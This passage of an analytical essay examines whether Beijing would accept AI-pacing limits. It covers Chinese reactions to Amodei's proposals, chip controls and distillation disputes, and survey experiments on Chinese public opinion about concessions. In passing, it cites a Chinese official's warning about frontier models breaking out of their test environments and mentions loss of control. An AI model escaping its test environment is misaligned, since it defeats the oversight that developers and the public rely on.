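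Amodei also wanted to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, a loophole the Commerce Department moved to close in November. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him predicting that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

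Chinese critics accused Amodei of a hidden agenda, but he wrote openly in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the United States' lead in AI. A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that China was supposed to slow down more than the United States.

The earlier inequality, with its invented numbers, shows why a refusal of such a package is hard to interpret. A Beijing near parity with modest hopes accepted a limit because it was worth 40, compared with 30 for racing. Suppose tighter chip controls cut 20 from the value of both the position a limit would lock in and the prize Beijing expected from racing. Beijing would still accept, by 20 to 10, because the controls would reduce both options equally. But if signing under those conditions also raised the loss of face from 5 to 20, accepting would be worth only 5, less than the 10 from racing, and Beijing would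 refuse. To outsiders this would look like unwillingness to slow down, although Beijing would have accepted the same limit without the added loss of face.

### Two ministries and two newspapers

China's commerce ministry spoke first, in response to an American accusation rather than to Amodei. On September 8, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The next day, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened firm countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

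Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also said Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony", trying to monopolise computing power, and showing its anxiety. The ministry added that China was ready for constructive talks on AI based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation".

The ministry made its statement three days before Amodei's essay came out, but Stan reported it as a reply to the essay. Global Times had quoted the statement in its article about the essay, which may explain the mistake. The ministry was complaining about hegemony, monopoly and American anxiety in a dispute that had nothing to do with the pace of AI development, so its statement doesn't show a Chinese ministry rejecting a slowdown. Chinese commentators who made the same complaints a few days later were repeating a standard response to American pressure on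 Chinese AI companies.

Global Times published its editorial on September 13. The paper belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and is usually blunter than the ministries. The editorial's headline, as reported in La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), accused America's "tech right" of using the Cold War playbook against Chinese AI. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial said Amodei wanted to "strangle" China's AI development to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

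That is close to what McGuire had recommended in May. It describes Amodei's plan less exactly, since he wrote that the three steps didn't have to happen strictly in order. But he wanted to widen the lead over China in the next three to five years, so any talks with Beijing in that period would take place while China was falling further behind.

According to Laurie Chen of Reuters, the editorial acknowledged the danger, warning that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This is an argument for including China in a safety arrangement, but it doesn't indicate whether China would accept a limit once included.

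The foreign ministry responded more mildly to the slowdown debate. On September 14 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance. He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development.

Guo's remark leaves it unclear whether he was accusing the Americans of spreading fear about AI or about China. Watching America's *China Has Slammed the US for ‘Fearmongering’ around AI* (2026) takes the first reading, while the headline of a Global Times article published that night refers to fearmongering over China. The second reading, in which the foreign ministry was objecting only to warnings about China and not dismissing warnings about AI, fits better with what other Chinese officials were saying. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration had warned about frontier models that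 break out of their test environments, which is much the same danger that worried Amodei.

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, linked the essay most explicitly to China's progress. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper as calling the essay, and support for it from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, "a response to Chinese competition" and to regulatory pressure from Washington. China Daily said the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home, and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It also cited DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 as proof that American attempts to hold China back had failed.

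Yet the same article ended by urging the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety. It objected that the American companies had drafted the rules before announcing who could take part. Amodei did plan to involve China, but separately from the step in which companies in democratic countries would set standards among themselves. If Washington then asked China to adopt those standards, Cai Cuihong's complaint about being brought into other people's frameworks would apply.

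### Which part did China refuse?

Chinese experts interviewed by Global Times also raised differing objections. Some of these objections would disappear if Washington offered a joint slowdown and dropped the demands about chips.

| Speaker | Objection | Would dropping the chip demands answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang, telecoms commentator | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead | Yes |
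| Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance | Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source rivals | Partly |
| China Daily | American companies are writing the rules before inviting China | No, but an early invitation might |
| Ma Jihua, telecoms industry expert | American companies want others to slow down while they keep running | No, but proof that they had slowed might |
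| Liu Shaoshan, director of embodied AI at a Shenzhen research institute | AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate the danger | No |

Xiang's objection is the easiest to address. According to Global Times, he called the essay contradictory because it accepted that pacing AI development globally would need Chinese cooperation but also recommended restrictions on chips, computing power and models. He didn't say that China should refuse to pace its own development if the restrictions were lifted.

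Liu Shaoshan, who used to work with Amodei, takes the hardest line. He argues that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. A government that accepted this argument would see little reason to slow down on any terms. But Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously, so he seems to doubt the companies' motives more than the risks.

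Ma's objection amounts to a demand for verification. If nobody will really slow down, as he says, a promise to do so can't be trusted unless outsiders can check it. Amodei's embedded evaluators were meant to do that checking, but Ma's comments to Global Times don't mention them. The evaluators also met a small part of CCTV's demand for outside audits of American companies, though only at Anthropic.

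Neither the distillation advisory of September 8 nor the chip rental rule of November 16 came with an offer to slow down, and Beijing answered both with accusations of hegemony and coercion and threats of retaliation. So the chip and distillation demands in Amodei's essay would have been enough on their own to produce most of what Chinese officials and newspapers said about it. The reaction to the essay therefore can't show whether Beijing would reject a slowdown that bound both countries equally, and nobody has yet offered one without new controls attached.

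### Progress as a reason for suspicion

The reaction shows how Chinese commentators explain American calls for restraint. Experts in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report (Qi, 2026), thought that two seemingly opposite American positions came from the same desire to contain China, and that China's progress had made this desire more urgent. Amodei wanted to slow down, while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

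Ma said that a front-runner who is struggling to keep its lead would like its rivals to slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for American companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. On Li's account, a slowdown would be an American concession made to hide the companies' disappointing results.

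In principle, an American request for a slowdown could make one easier for Beijing to justify at home, because a government loses less face by agreeing to a truce if it can say its rival asked for it. Neither Li nor any of the experts Qi quoted drew this conclusion. They treated the request as a reason for distrust, assuming that whatever Washington wanted must be bad for China. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to find an offer less attractive just because a rival made it.

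Qi cited the 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index to show that American anxiety was justified. That figure dated from March, and the gap had since widened. Qi also quoted JPMorgan, which said that Chinese models were close to the frontier but that the United States still led in capability.

These comments give the overtaking view some support. If Chinese leaders think as Ma does, each successful release makes an American proposal for restraint look more like an attempt to stop China from catching up. But the commentators did not predict that China would win. They said a slowdown would make China less likely to close the gap, which is a weaker reason to refuse one than the loss of an expected victory.

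China probably would not have trusted the proposal more if it were further behind in AI, either. The Soviet Union was just as suspicious of the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bomb, and Chinese analysts were just as suspicious of American arms control proposals when China's arsenal was tiny. Such suspicion seems to be common however far behind a country is. When China is close to parity, commentators can give a more flattering reason for their suspicion, which is that America is afraid.

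Chinese experts also made an argument against racing that would apply to anyone. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports their warning that a winner could not escape the risks of AI and that cooperation was the only way forward. They were arguing against Donald Trump, who had said on September 13 that "whoever wins AI wins". In terms of the earlier inequality, they meant that the harm from racing stays high even for the side that comes first.

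If Chinese leaders believed this about themselves, the overtaking view would be much weaker, because expecting to win would no longer be a good reason to refuse a limit. However, in Chen's account, the experts urged the United States to stop thinking about AI in winner-takes-all terms, and didn't ask what China should give up for the same reason.

### What scholars propose when they want a deal

Xiao Qian appears in both kinds of Chinese commentary. In September Xiao told Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect his company's competitive advantage. In the English-language essay that proposed a joint technical working group, Xiao wrote that the two countries' thinking on safety was converging even as Kimi K3 deepened their distrust. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe both that Amodei is protecting his business and that the dangers are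 real. But a person who read only the Global Times comments would think Chinese experts much less willing to cooperate than a person who read only the essay.

Xiao's essay also suggests that better Chinese models make it easier for Chinese and American experts to agree on what could go wrong, but give Washington a reason to threaten sanctions, which makes it harder for Beijing to be seen cooperating.

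Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI incidents, including when developers should slow or halt training. This would take the incident channel well beyond warnings, because an agreed trigger for halting training would limit development, even if it applied only occasionally.

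Such a limit would suit a country slightly behind. It would impose no burden until something went wrong, and the best-known break-ins of 2026 all involved American models. If that pattern continued, most of the halts would at first fall on American companies, even though the rule applied equally to both countries, and Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. The burden on China would grow as its own agents became capable of causing similar trouble. A fair test of the overtaking view would be whether Chinese experts still supported the idea at that point.

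CICIR's claim in May that only China and the United States could lead a response to AI risks gives some support to the parity view. By this reasoning, China's standing gives it a duty to cooperate, and it could hardly claim to be one of two leaders if it were far behind. But China could accept a duty to lead without being willing to accept limits. CICIR also made the claim when China was about eight months behind, so its analysts evidently did not think cooperation had to wait for the gap to close.

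The clearest statement on the other side is Wang Jisi's report of a common Chinese belief that Washington will change only once China is the stronger power. Wang was describing what others believed, and he was writing about power in general, not AI. But anyone who applied this belief to AI would want to overtake the United States before settling anything important.

### In the laboratories

Engineers have been franker than officials about why they keep going. On September 13, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal post on WeChat that spread widely in Chinese technology circles. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a chip, and he expects that within six months to a year AI will write them as well as he does.

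He said he continued because, even if he slacked off or deliberately held up DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career in the same way. He called it a "cruel arms race" that he had no choice but to join. Someone who feels trapped in a race might welcome an agreement that stopped everybody, because it would remove that reason to continue.

But Liu also said he wouldn't want the race to stop with an American company in front, because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu said he had chosen DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

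Taken literally, Liu's comparison implies a level of enmity close to the highest in *Racing to the Precipice*. At that highest level, a follower has no reason to sign a pact, whatever the size of the gap. Amodei also comes close to that level, since he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. If both sides feel this way, they can't solve the problem by agreeing on the size of the gap.

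Liu doesn't speak for DeepSeek. According to Zhang, the company didn't endorse the post or ask Liu to remove it, and it was still online five days later. Several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically, and comments on sites where Chinese technologists gather were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu is therefore not alone in his view, although people who disagreed had less reason to comment.

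Zhang thinks Chinese and American experts misread each other's motives. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American companies do, and tend to miss how strongly some Americans believe what they say. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI because he believed in democracy. The attendee asked whether that was really the only reason. The experts in Global Times similarly attributed the essay to Anthropic's competition with cheaper Chinese models and the valuations of American AI companies.

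Correcting this mistake might not help much. If Chinese readers believed that Amodei was sincerely worried about losing control of AI, they would have more reason to consider slowing down for their own sake. But they would also have to believe that he sincerely wants China to stay behind. A company that thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe has little reason to settle for a better deal, as a company that only wants to protect its profits might.

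Engineers and state newspapers also describe the gap differently. In January 2026 leading figures in Chinese AI publicly doubted that they would catch up soon, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed a shortage of chip production capacity. In September and October the newspapers quoted gaps of about 3 percent. Kimi K3 came out in between, which explains some of the change in mood. The rest may reflect each group's interests, since engineers who want more chips benefit from stressing the shortage, while newspapers that want to show American controls failing benefit from playing it down.

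The pressure view depends heavily on which of these accounts reaches Chinese leaders. McGuire says Beijing refuses concessions because it believes it can catch up. If leaders listen mainly to their engineers, they already know that China is some way behind and short of computing power, and they have kept refusing anyway. Bad news alone is then unlikely to change their minds.

### What Xi says, and what nobody says

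Xi Jinping's statements on AI safety have hardly changed as the gap between Chinese and American models has shifted. In Shanghai in July 2026, around the time Kimi K3 was released, he called for keeping AI under human control. He did so again when he met Trump in November, when the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones.

A government can insist that people stay in control of AI while encouraging companies to improve it as fast as they can. China's latest safety framework does roughly that, warning about runaway AI while making innovation the first priority. In his reported remarks from July and November, Xi neither promised nor refused to slow down, so the remarks are compatible with all three views of how progress affects Beijing's willingness to accept safety concessions.

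No Chinese official, newspaper or expert quoted here says directly whether progress in AI has made Beijing more or less willing to accept limits. Everything above is inference from what they said about American motives, cooperation in general, or national power.

The most direct answer comes from an American, Peter Salib. He and Simon Goldstein argued in 2025 that near-parity favoured a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib predicts that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. The complaints about Amodei's essay fit the prediction well, since Chinese critics objected above all to the plan to widen the American lead. The prediction still allows for a deal that leaves China room to catch up.

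State media are a poor guide to what Beijing will do next. Global Times called the pacing essay a Cold War playbook on September 13, and a week later Vice-Premier He Lifeng was discussing AI with Scott Bessent in New York. The newspaper was telling Chinese and foreign readers how to think about an American businessman. Its editorial didn't bind the officials preparing for the talks, who may have found it useful to look tough just beforehand.

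Scholars who publish in English have a different incentive, which is to stress what the two countries share so that Americans will read them and invite them back. Their proposals show what Chinese experts with official connections feel free to suggest abroad. This helps in judging what Beijing might tolerate, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing has decided.

The lack of Chinese articles in favour of a pause is only weak evidence that nobody in China wants one, because writers have to worry about censorship. In his post, Liu Shengyu raised the possibility that AI might lead to communism, then broke off because he was worried about the censors. An author who hesitates over that would have to think very carefully before arguing that China can't win the AI race, or that it should agree to stop in second place. Officials also have a reason to keep quiet about any hope of overtaking the United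 States, because expressing it would help Americans who want tighter chip controls.

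## Chinese public opinion on concessions and on overtaking America

The parity and overtaking views both assume that the Chinese public could punish Beijing for signing an AI agreement, even though citizens won't vote on one. If most Chinese people don't mind concessions much, both views are somewhat weaker, although leaders could still refuse for their own reasons.

Beijing pays attention to public opinion. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung, 2026) cites a report that more than two million people in China work on monitoring public sentiment, and quotes Xi Jinping telling officials that public support is a matter of the party's "survival or extinction". When Donald Trump threatened tariffs in 2018, the Chinese government asked for public comments on how to respond, and later justified its retaliation by saying the public supported it.

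Beijing also has a motive to exaggerate how much public opinion constrains it, since a government that says it cannot concede more may get better terms. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room to compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion. Beijing's own account of how much face it would lose by conceding is therefore less useful than a direct test.

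### Measuring the cost of a concession

Ordinary polls measure loss of face poorly because people rarely know how much a future concession would annoy them. Survey experiments give randomly assigned groups slightly different stories and ask whether they approve. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in approval beyond chance comes from what was changed in the story.

The political scientists Kai Quek and Eddy Yeung ran a survey experiment on 1,601 Chinese and 1,913 American citizens in April and May 2023. Respondents read a hypothetical scenario set in 2025, in which the two countries were in a trade war that was costly to both. One country then removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods, and the other country responded. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country handled the situation.

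| Response to the first move | Chinese approval when China moves first | Chinese approval when the United States moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Removes tariffs on $150 billion of goods | 76% | about 79% |
| Removes tariffs on $100 billion | 76% | 77% |
| Removes tariffs on $50 billion | 67% | 84% |
| Removes none | 63% | 70% |

Chinese respondents' approval of a Chinese concession was 13 points lower when the United States didn't match it than when it did. Each group had only about 200 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. Most Chinese respondents still approved of the unmatched concession. Approval fell further among Americans, from 79 to 60 percent, when China didn't match a US concession.

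When the United States made the first concession, large majorities of Chinese respondents approved of any concession in return, even one bigger than the American one. But 70 percent also approved if China refused to respond, so Beijing could have either reciprocated or refused with majority approval.

If people judge AI agreements in the same way, Beijing would lose little public support by accepting a limit that the United States clearly matched. It would lose nearly as much support over a limit that the United States only partly matched as over one that the United States ignored. This fits the Chinese demand that any rules bind American companies too.

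It also supports part of the parity view, since people seem to care whether a bargain is equal. But Quek and Yeung varied what each side gave up and did not say which side was stronger. A country that is behind can still sign an equal bargain, as China did in Lima in 2024, so it may not need near-parity to avoid losing much face.

An AI pause would be harder to judge than a tariff cut. A pause that stopped both countries where they stood would apply the same terms to each but leave China second. Chinese citizens might see it as an equal exchange, like $100 billion for $100 billion, or an unequal one, like $100 billion for $50 billion. The size of the gap could matter a great deal, because being second is much easier to overlook when China is only a few months behind.

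### Backing down in a crisis

The best-known Chinese experiments are about territory. In 2015, Quek and Johnston (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017) described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan to Chinese respondents and measured approval of a leader who made concessions. They also tested whether different ways of presenting the retreat changed that approval. The last column below is not from their study and gives a rough AI equivalent for each way of presenting the retreat.

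| How the leader backed down | Approval, compared with the baseline for conceding | Rough equivalent in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Promised economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Accepting a limit while retaliating over chips |
| Invoked China's peaceful identity | Higher | Calling the limit a Chinese contribution to global safety |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher | Hard to use, because the limit could itself slow development |
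| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher | Negotiating the limit through a UN body |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Accepting a limit under open American pressure |

Beijing already uses two of these approaches when it calls for a UN process and for human control of AI, so it could probably defend a modest concession at home without much new effort.

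The result for American threats counts against the pressure view. Quek and Johnston conclude that if opinion constrains Chinese leaders at all, an American strategy of punishing China may leave them even less room to concede. Chris McGuire wants Beijing to fear American reprisal if it cheats. That fear might make a limit more attractive to Chinese leaders while making it harder for them to be seen accepting one. However, McGuire proposes export controls rather than military threats, and export controls may provoke less anger.

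*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2023) reports three experiments conducted in China during the trade war. Reminding people of American protectionism made them less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States specifically. If chip controls have a similar effect, they could make accepting a safety agreement a greater loss of face for Beijing before Washington has proposed one.

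*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two national experiments on how Chinese internet users react when their government talks tough and then does nothing. The experiments ran between October 2015 and March 2016. One used a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing.

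Beijing's warnings of "countermeasures" over chips are vague enough to count as bluster. The comparison with threats of war is loose, but it suggests that angry statements about export controls don't commit Beijing to much, so it can denounce Washington and negotiate soon afterward without appearing to back down.

Weiss and Dafoe also found that people were more willing to accept restraint when the government linked it to future success. An AI pause would fit this argument well, because Chinese leaders could say that it would give Huawei time to catch up in chips and China time to pass the United States later. But this is also the argument most likely to convince Washington that Beijing meant to cheat.

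Quek and John Koo found a similar problem in an experiment during the trade war, according to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Some ways of describing a retreat as a win made it less damaging to the Chinese government. That benefit could disappear if the United States claimed a win in the same language, even if it had backed down. Both governments would want to claim victory after signing an AI agreement, and each public would hear the other government's claim.

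After an international tribunal rejected Chinese claims in the South China Sea, Jessica Chen Weiss advised Washington to minimize publicity, because drawing attention to China's loss of face would increase domestic pressure on Beijing to respond (Weiss 2016, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*). Trump is unlikely to follow this advice.

### Why a limit on AI is not an island

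Territory is hard for any government to compromise on. In a survey published by China Focus (2025), 79.7 percent of Chinese respondents supported maintaining the country's border claims with India even at the risk of conflict. People can see on a map when a border moves, but few would notice a limit on the size of a training run unless the state media reported it. Beijing also would not have threatened force over such a limit beforehand.

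For these reasons, the crisis experiments probably overstate how much face Beijing would lose by accepting a technical agreement. The tariff experiment may be a better guide because it described a negotiated exchange between China and the United States. But tariffs are familiar and easy to compare in dollars, while hardly anyone could tell whether two limits on AI were equal.

Inspection could make an AI agreement feel more like a territorial dispute. People could easily picture American officials counting chips inside a Chinese data centre, and the image could remind them of China's "national humiliation" by foreign powers between the 1840s and 1940s. But such memories don't always make people hostile to restraint. Weiss and Dafoe found that reminders of past foreign injustice raised approval of diplomatic approaches.

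Compromise can be popular even when territory is at stake. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes a 2013 survey in five Chinese cities about island disputes. Over 57 percent of respondents supported a negotiated compromise and 61 percent supported UN arbitration, but 41 percent thought sending troops should be an option in the dispute with Japan. Respondents could approve of several policies, so Beijing could probably have found majority support for more than one course.

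Scholars disagree about how hawkish the Chinese public is. A study of five surveys, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018), found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, with internet users and elites more hawkish still. According to CSIS's *Public Opinion in China*, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu argue that many Chinese people are very patriotic but very few support war, especially among the wealthier and better educated. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can want a tougher government without wanting a war. That person may also have no opinion about AI testing.

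Public opinion might also make it harder for Beijing to abandon a limit it had signed. Political scientists use the term "Type II audience cost" for the disapproval a leader faces after promising restraint and then escalating. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, designed an experiment with eight versions of a territorial dispute to study this in China. If the effect applied to AI, breaking a widely publicised pledge would draw more disapproval than breaking a quiet one. That is a reason to publicise a pledge, which conflicts with Weiss's advice.

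### Expecting to win, or just feeling proud

Surveys show that the Chinese public is confident about China and distrusts the United States, but not that it expects China to win the AI race. The most useful survey is by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, which questioned Chinese citizens between April 25 and June 16, 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, reports that respondents overwhelmingly wanted China to take a leading role in the world but were divided over whether it should share leadership or seek dominance.

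Chinese people who want their country to share global leadership might be happy with an agreement between equals, and even proud of it. Those who want China to dominate would be more likely to feel that their country had stopped too soon. Leaders can therefore find some public support whether they accept such an agreement or reject it.

Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 17 percent of respondents in the same survey called the United States a friend of China and 83 percent said it was not. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports a separate survey in which feelings toward the United States fell from 37 to 34 on a 100-point scale in the second half of 2025. A year of Chinese success in AI did not make people feel warmer toward the United States, though tariffs probably had more to do with that than AI did.

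In the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an annual survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, respondents expected China's global influence to keep growing, with rapid advances in military and technological capabilities. They believed the United States was trying to contain China's development, but still supported economic cooperation with it. The previous year's report found that respondents directed their hostility at the American government, not at ordinary Americans.

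People who expect technology to advance rapidly don't necessarily expect China to overtake the United States, because they may expect fast progress in both countries and no change in their order. It would be better to ask people which country is ahead in AI and which will be ahead in five years. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the present, 36 percent said that China was more advanced, Seth and Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post in 2026. American models were ahead on most tests, so even a public with a free press can misjudge the race.

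DeepSeek's success lifted the national mood. *China Is Feeling Strong and Senses an American Retreat*, a press article, calls DeepSeek a catalyst for a surge in technological confidence after the economic gloom of 2023 and 2024. Feng Ji, a prominent Chinese game developer, invoked China's "national destiny" when praising DeepSeek. The phrase could express a belief that China is bound to win, or relief that it had not been left behind.

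Technology may matter especially to Chinese pride. In parallel surveys summarised on the University of Hong Kong page, Quek, Jiaqian Ni and Mengqiao Wang found that Americans tend to be proud of their country's ideals, while Chinese people tend to be proud of material achievements. A successful AI model is one such achievement. But a proud public may be satisfied if China matches the United States, and would feel cheated by an agreement between equals only if it expected China to end up ahead.

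Overconfidence could turn pride into that expectation. The article on China's mood also reports two surveys by a researcher named Huang, in which Chinese people thought their country was far more widely admired around the world than Pew and Gallup surveys indicated. If they also overestimate China's position in AI, they might see even a generous agreement as a concession by the winning side.

Yet the South China Sea case suggests that confidence can make people more willing to accept a binding process. When Weiss and Dafoe asked about a hypothetical arbitration of China's territorial disputes, roughly 60 percent of respondents expected a total or partial Chinese victory, and about 20 percent expected a loss. A majority supported arbitration, and Weiss suggests this optimism may be why. A public that expected China to do well under an AI agreement might similarly support signing it, then turn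 against it if American models stayed ahead. In that case, success would make an agreement easier to sign but also more difficult to sustain, as parity may have done for détente.

### What Chinese respondents can safely say

Answering questions about the government's conduct carries some risk in China, so researchers word their questions to reduce it. Quek and Yeung asked whether people approved of how their country had handled the trade war, without mentioning its leader or government. Fear probably shrinks the differences in approval between groups, because people who are reluctant to disapprove of anything will approve of both a good deal and a bad one. If fear instead raised approval by the same amount in every group, it would not affect comparisons between them.

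Chinese approval in the tariff experiment ranged only from 63 to 84 percent, while American approval ranged from 45 to 79. Chinese respondents may be more tolerant of a bad bargain, or they may be more careful about complaining. Researchers can partly get around this caution with a list experiment. They show everyone the same few harmless statements, add a sensitive one for half the group, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the average is 2.1 without the sensitive statement and 2.5 with it, about 40 percent agree with that statement, and nobody has had to admit it. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add a lot of noise.

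State media also shape the opinions that researchers measure. Weiss describes Beijing both stoking and suppressing nationalism over the South China Sea. After the 2016 ruling, state media told readers that the best response was to ignore it. Quek and Samuel Chan tested persuasion techniques that the government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The techniques made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they still disliked it. They were less effective on highly patriotic people, unless it was obvious that the government was trying to persuade them.

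This control has limits. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation that includes an experiment on the outcomes of trade-war bargaining, warns against exaggerating the state's influence, because citizens make their own calculations about a conflict. It also finds that support for hawkish policies can fade, which gives leaders a reason to back down. Beijing could probably prepare the public for a warning channel or shared testing. Foreign inspectors would be harder to justify to the public, and Beijing might not try unless its leaders already wanted the agreement.

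None of the experiments above changed what people believed about China's position in AI, so they can't show whether near-parity makes concessions a greater or smaller loss of face. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* comes closest in method. In it, Myrick and Wang made some Chinese respondents more aware of political polarisation in the United States, then compared their views on Chinese foreign policy with those of other respondents. A similar experiment could give some respondents information about the AI race.

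An experiment to measure the face cost would need three versions of a news report. In one, China is far behind; in another, it is nearly level and experts expect it to stay there; and in the third, it is nearly level and experts expect it to take the lead. Half the readers of each version would then learn that Beijing had accepted a limit on frontier models that the United States had matched, and half that Beijing had refused. The face cost in each version is approval when Beijing refuses minus approval when it accepts. These measurements could replace the values of 15, 5 and 20 that the earlier illustration invented for the three situations.

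If the parity view is right, Beijing should lose less public support by conceding in the second version than in the first. If the overtaking view is right, it should lose more in the third than in the second. Researchers would need about 730 people in each of the six groups, or nearly 4,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point change in that loss. They might be able to use real evidence for a small or large gap, since Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent and CAISI's of eight months were both published in the spring of 2026.
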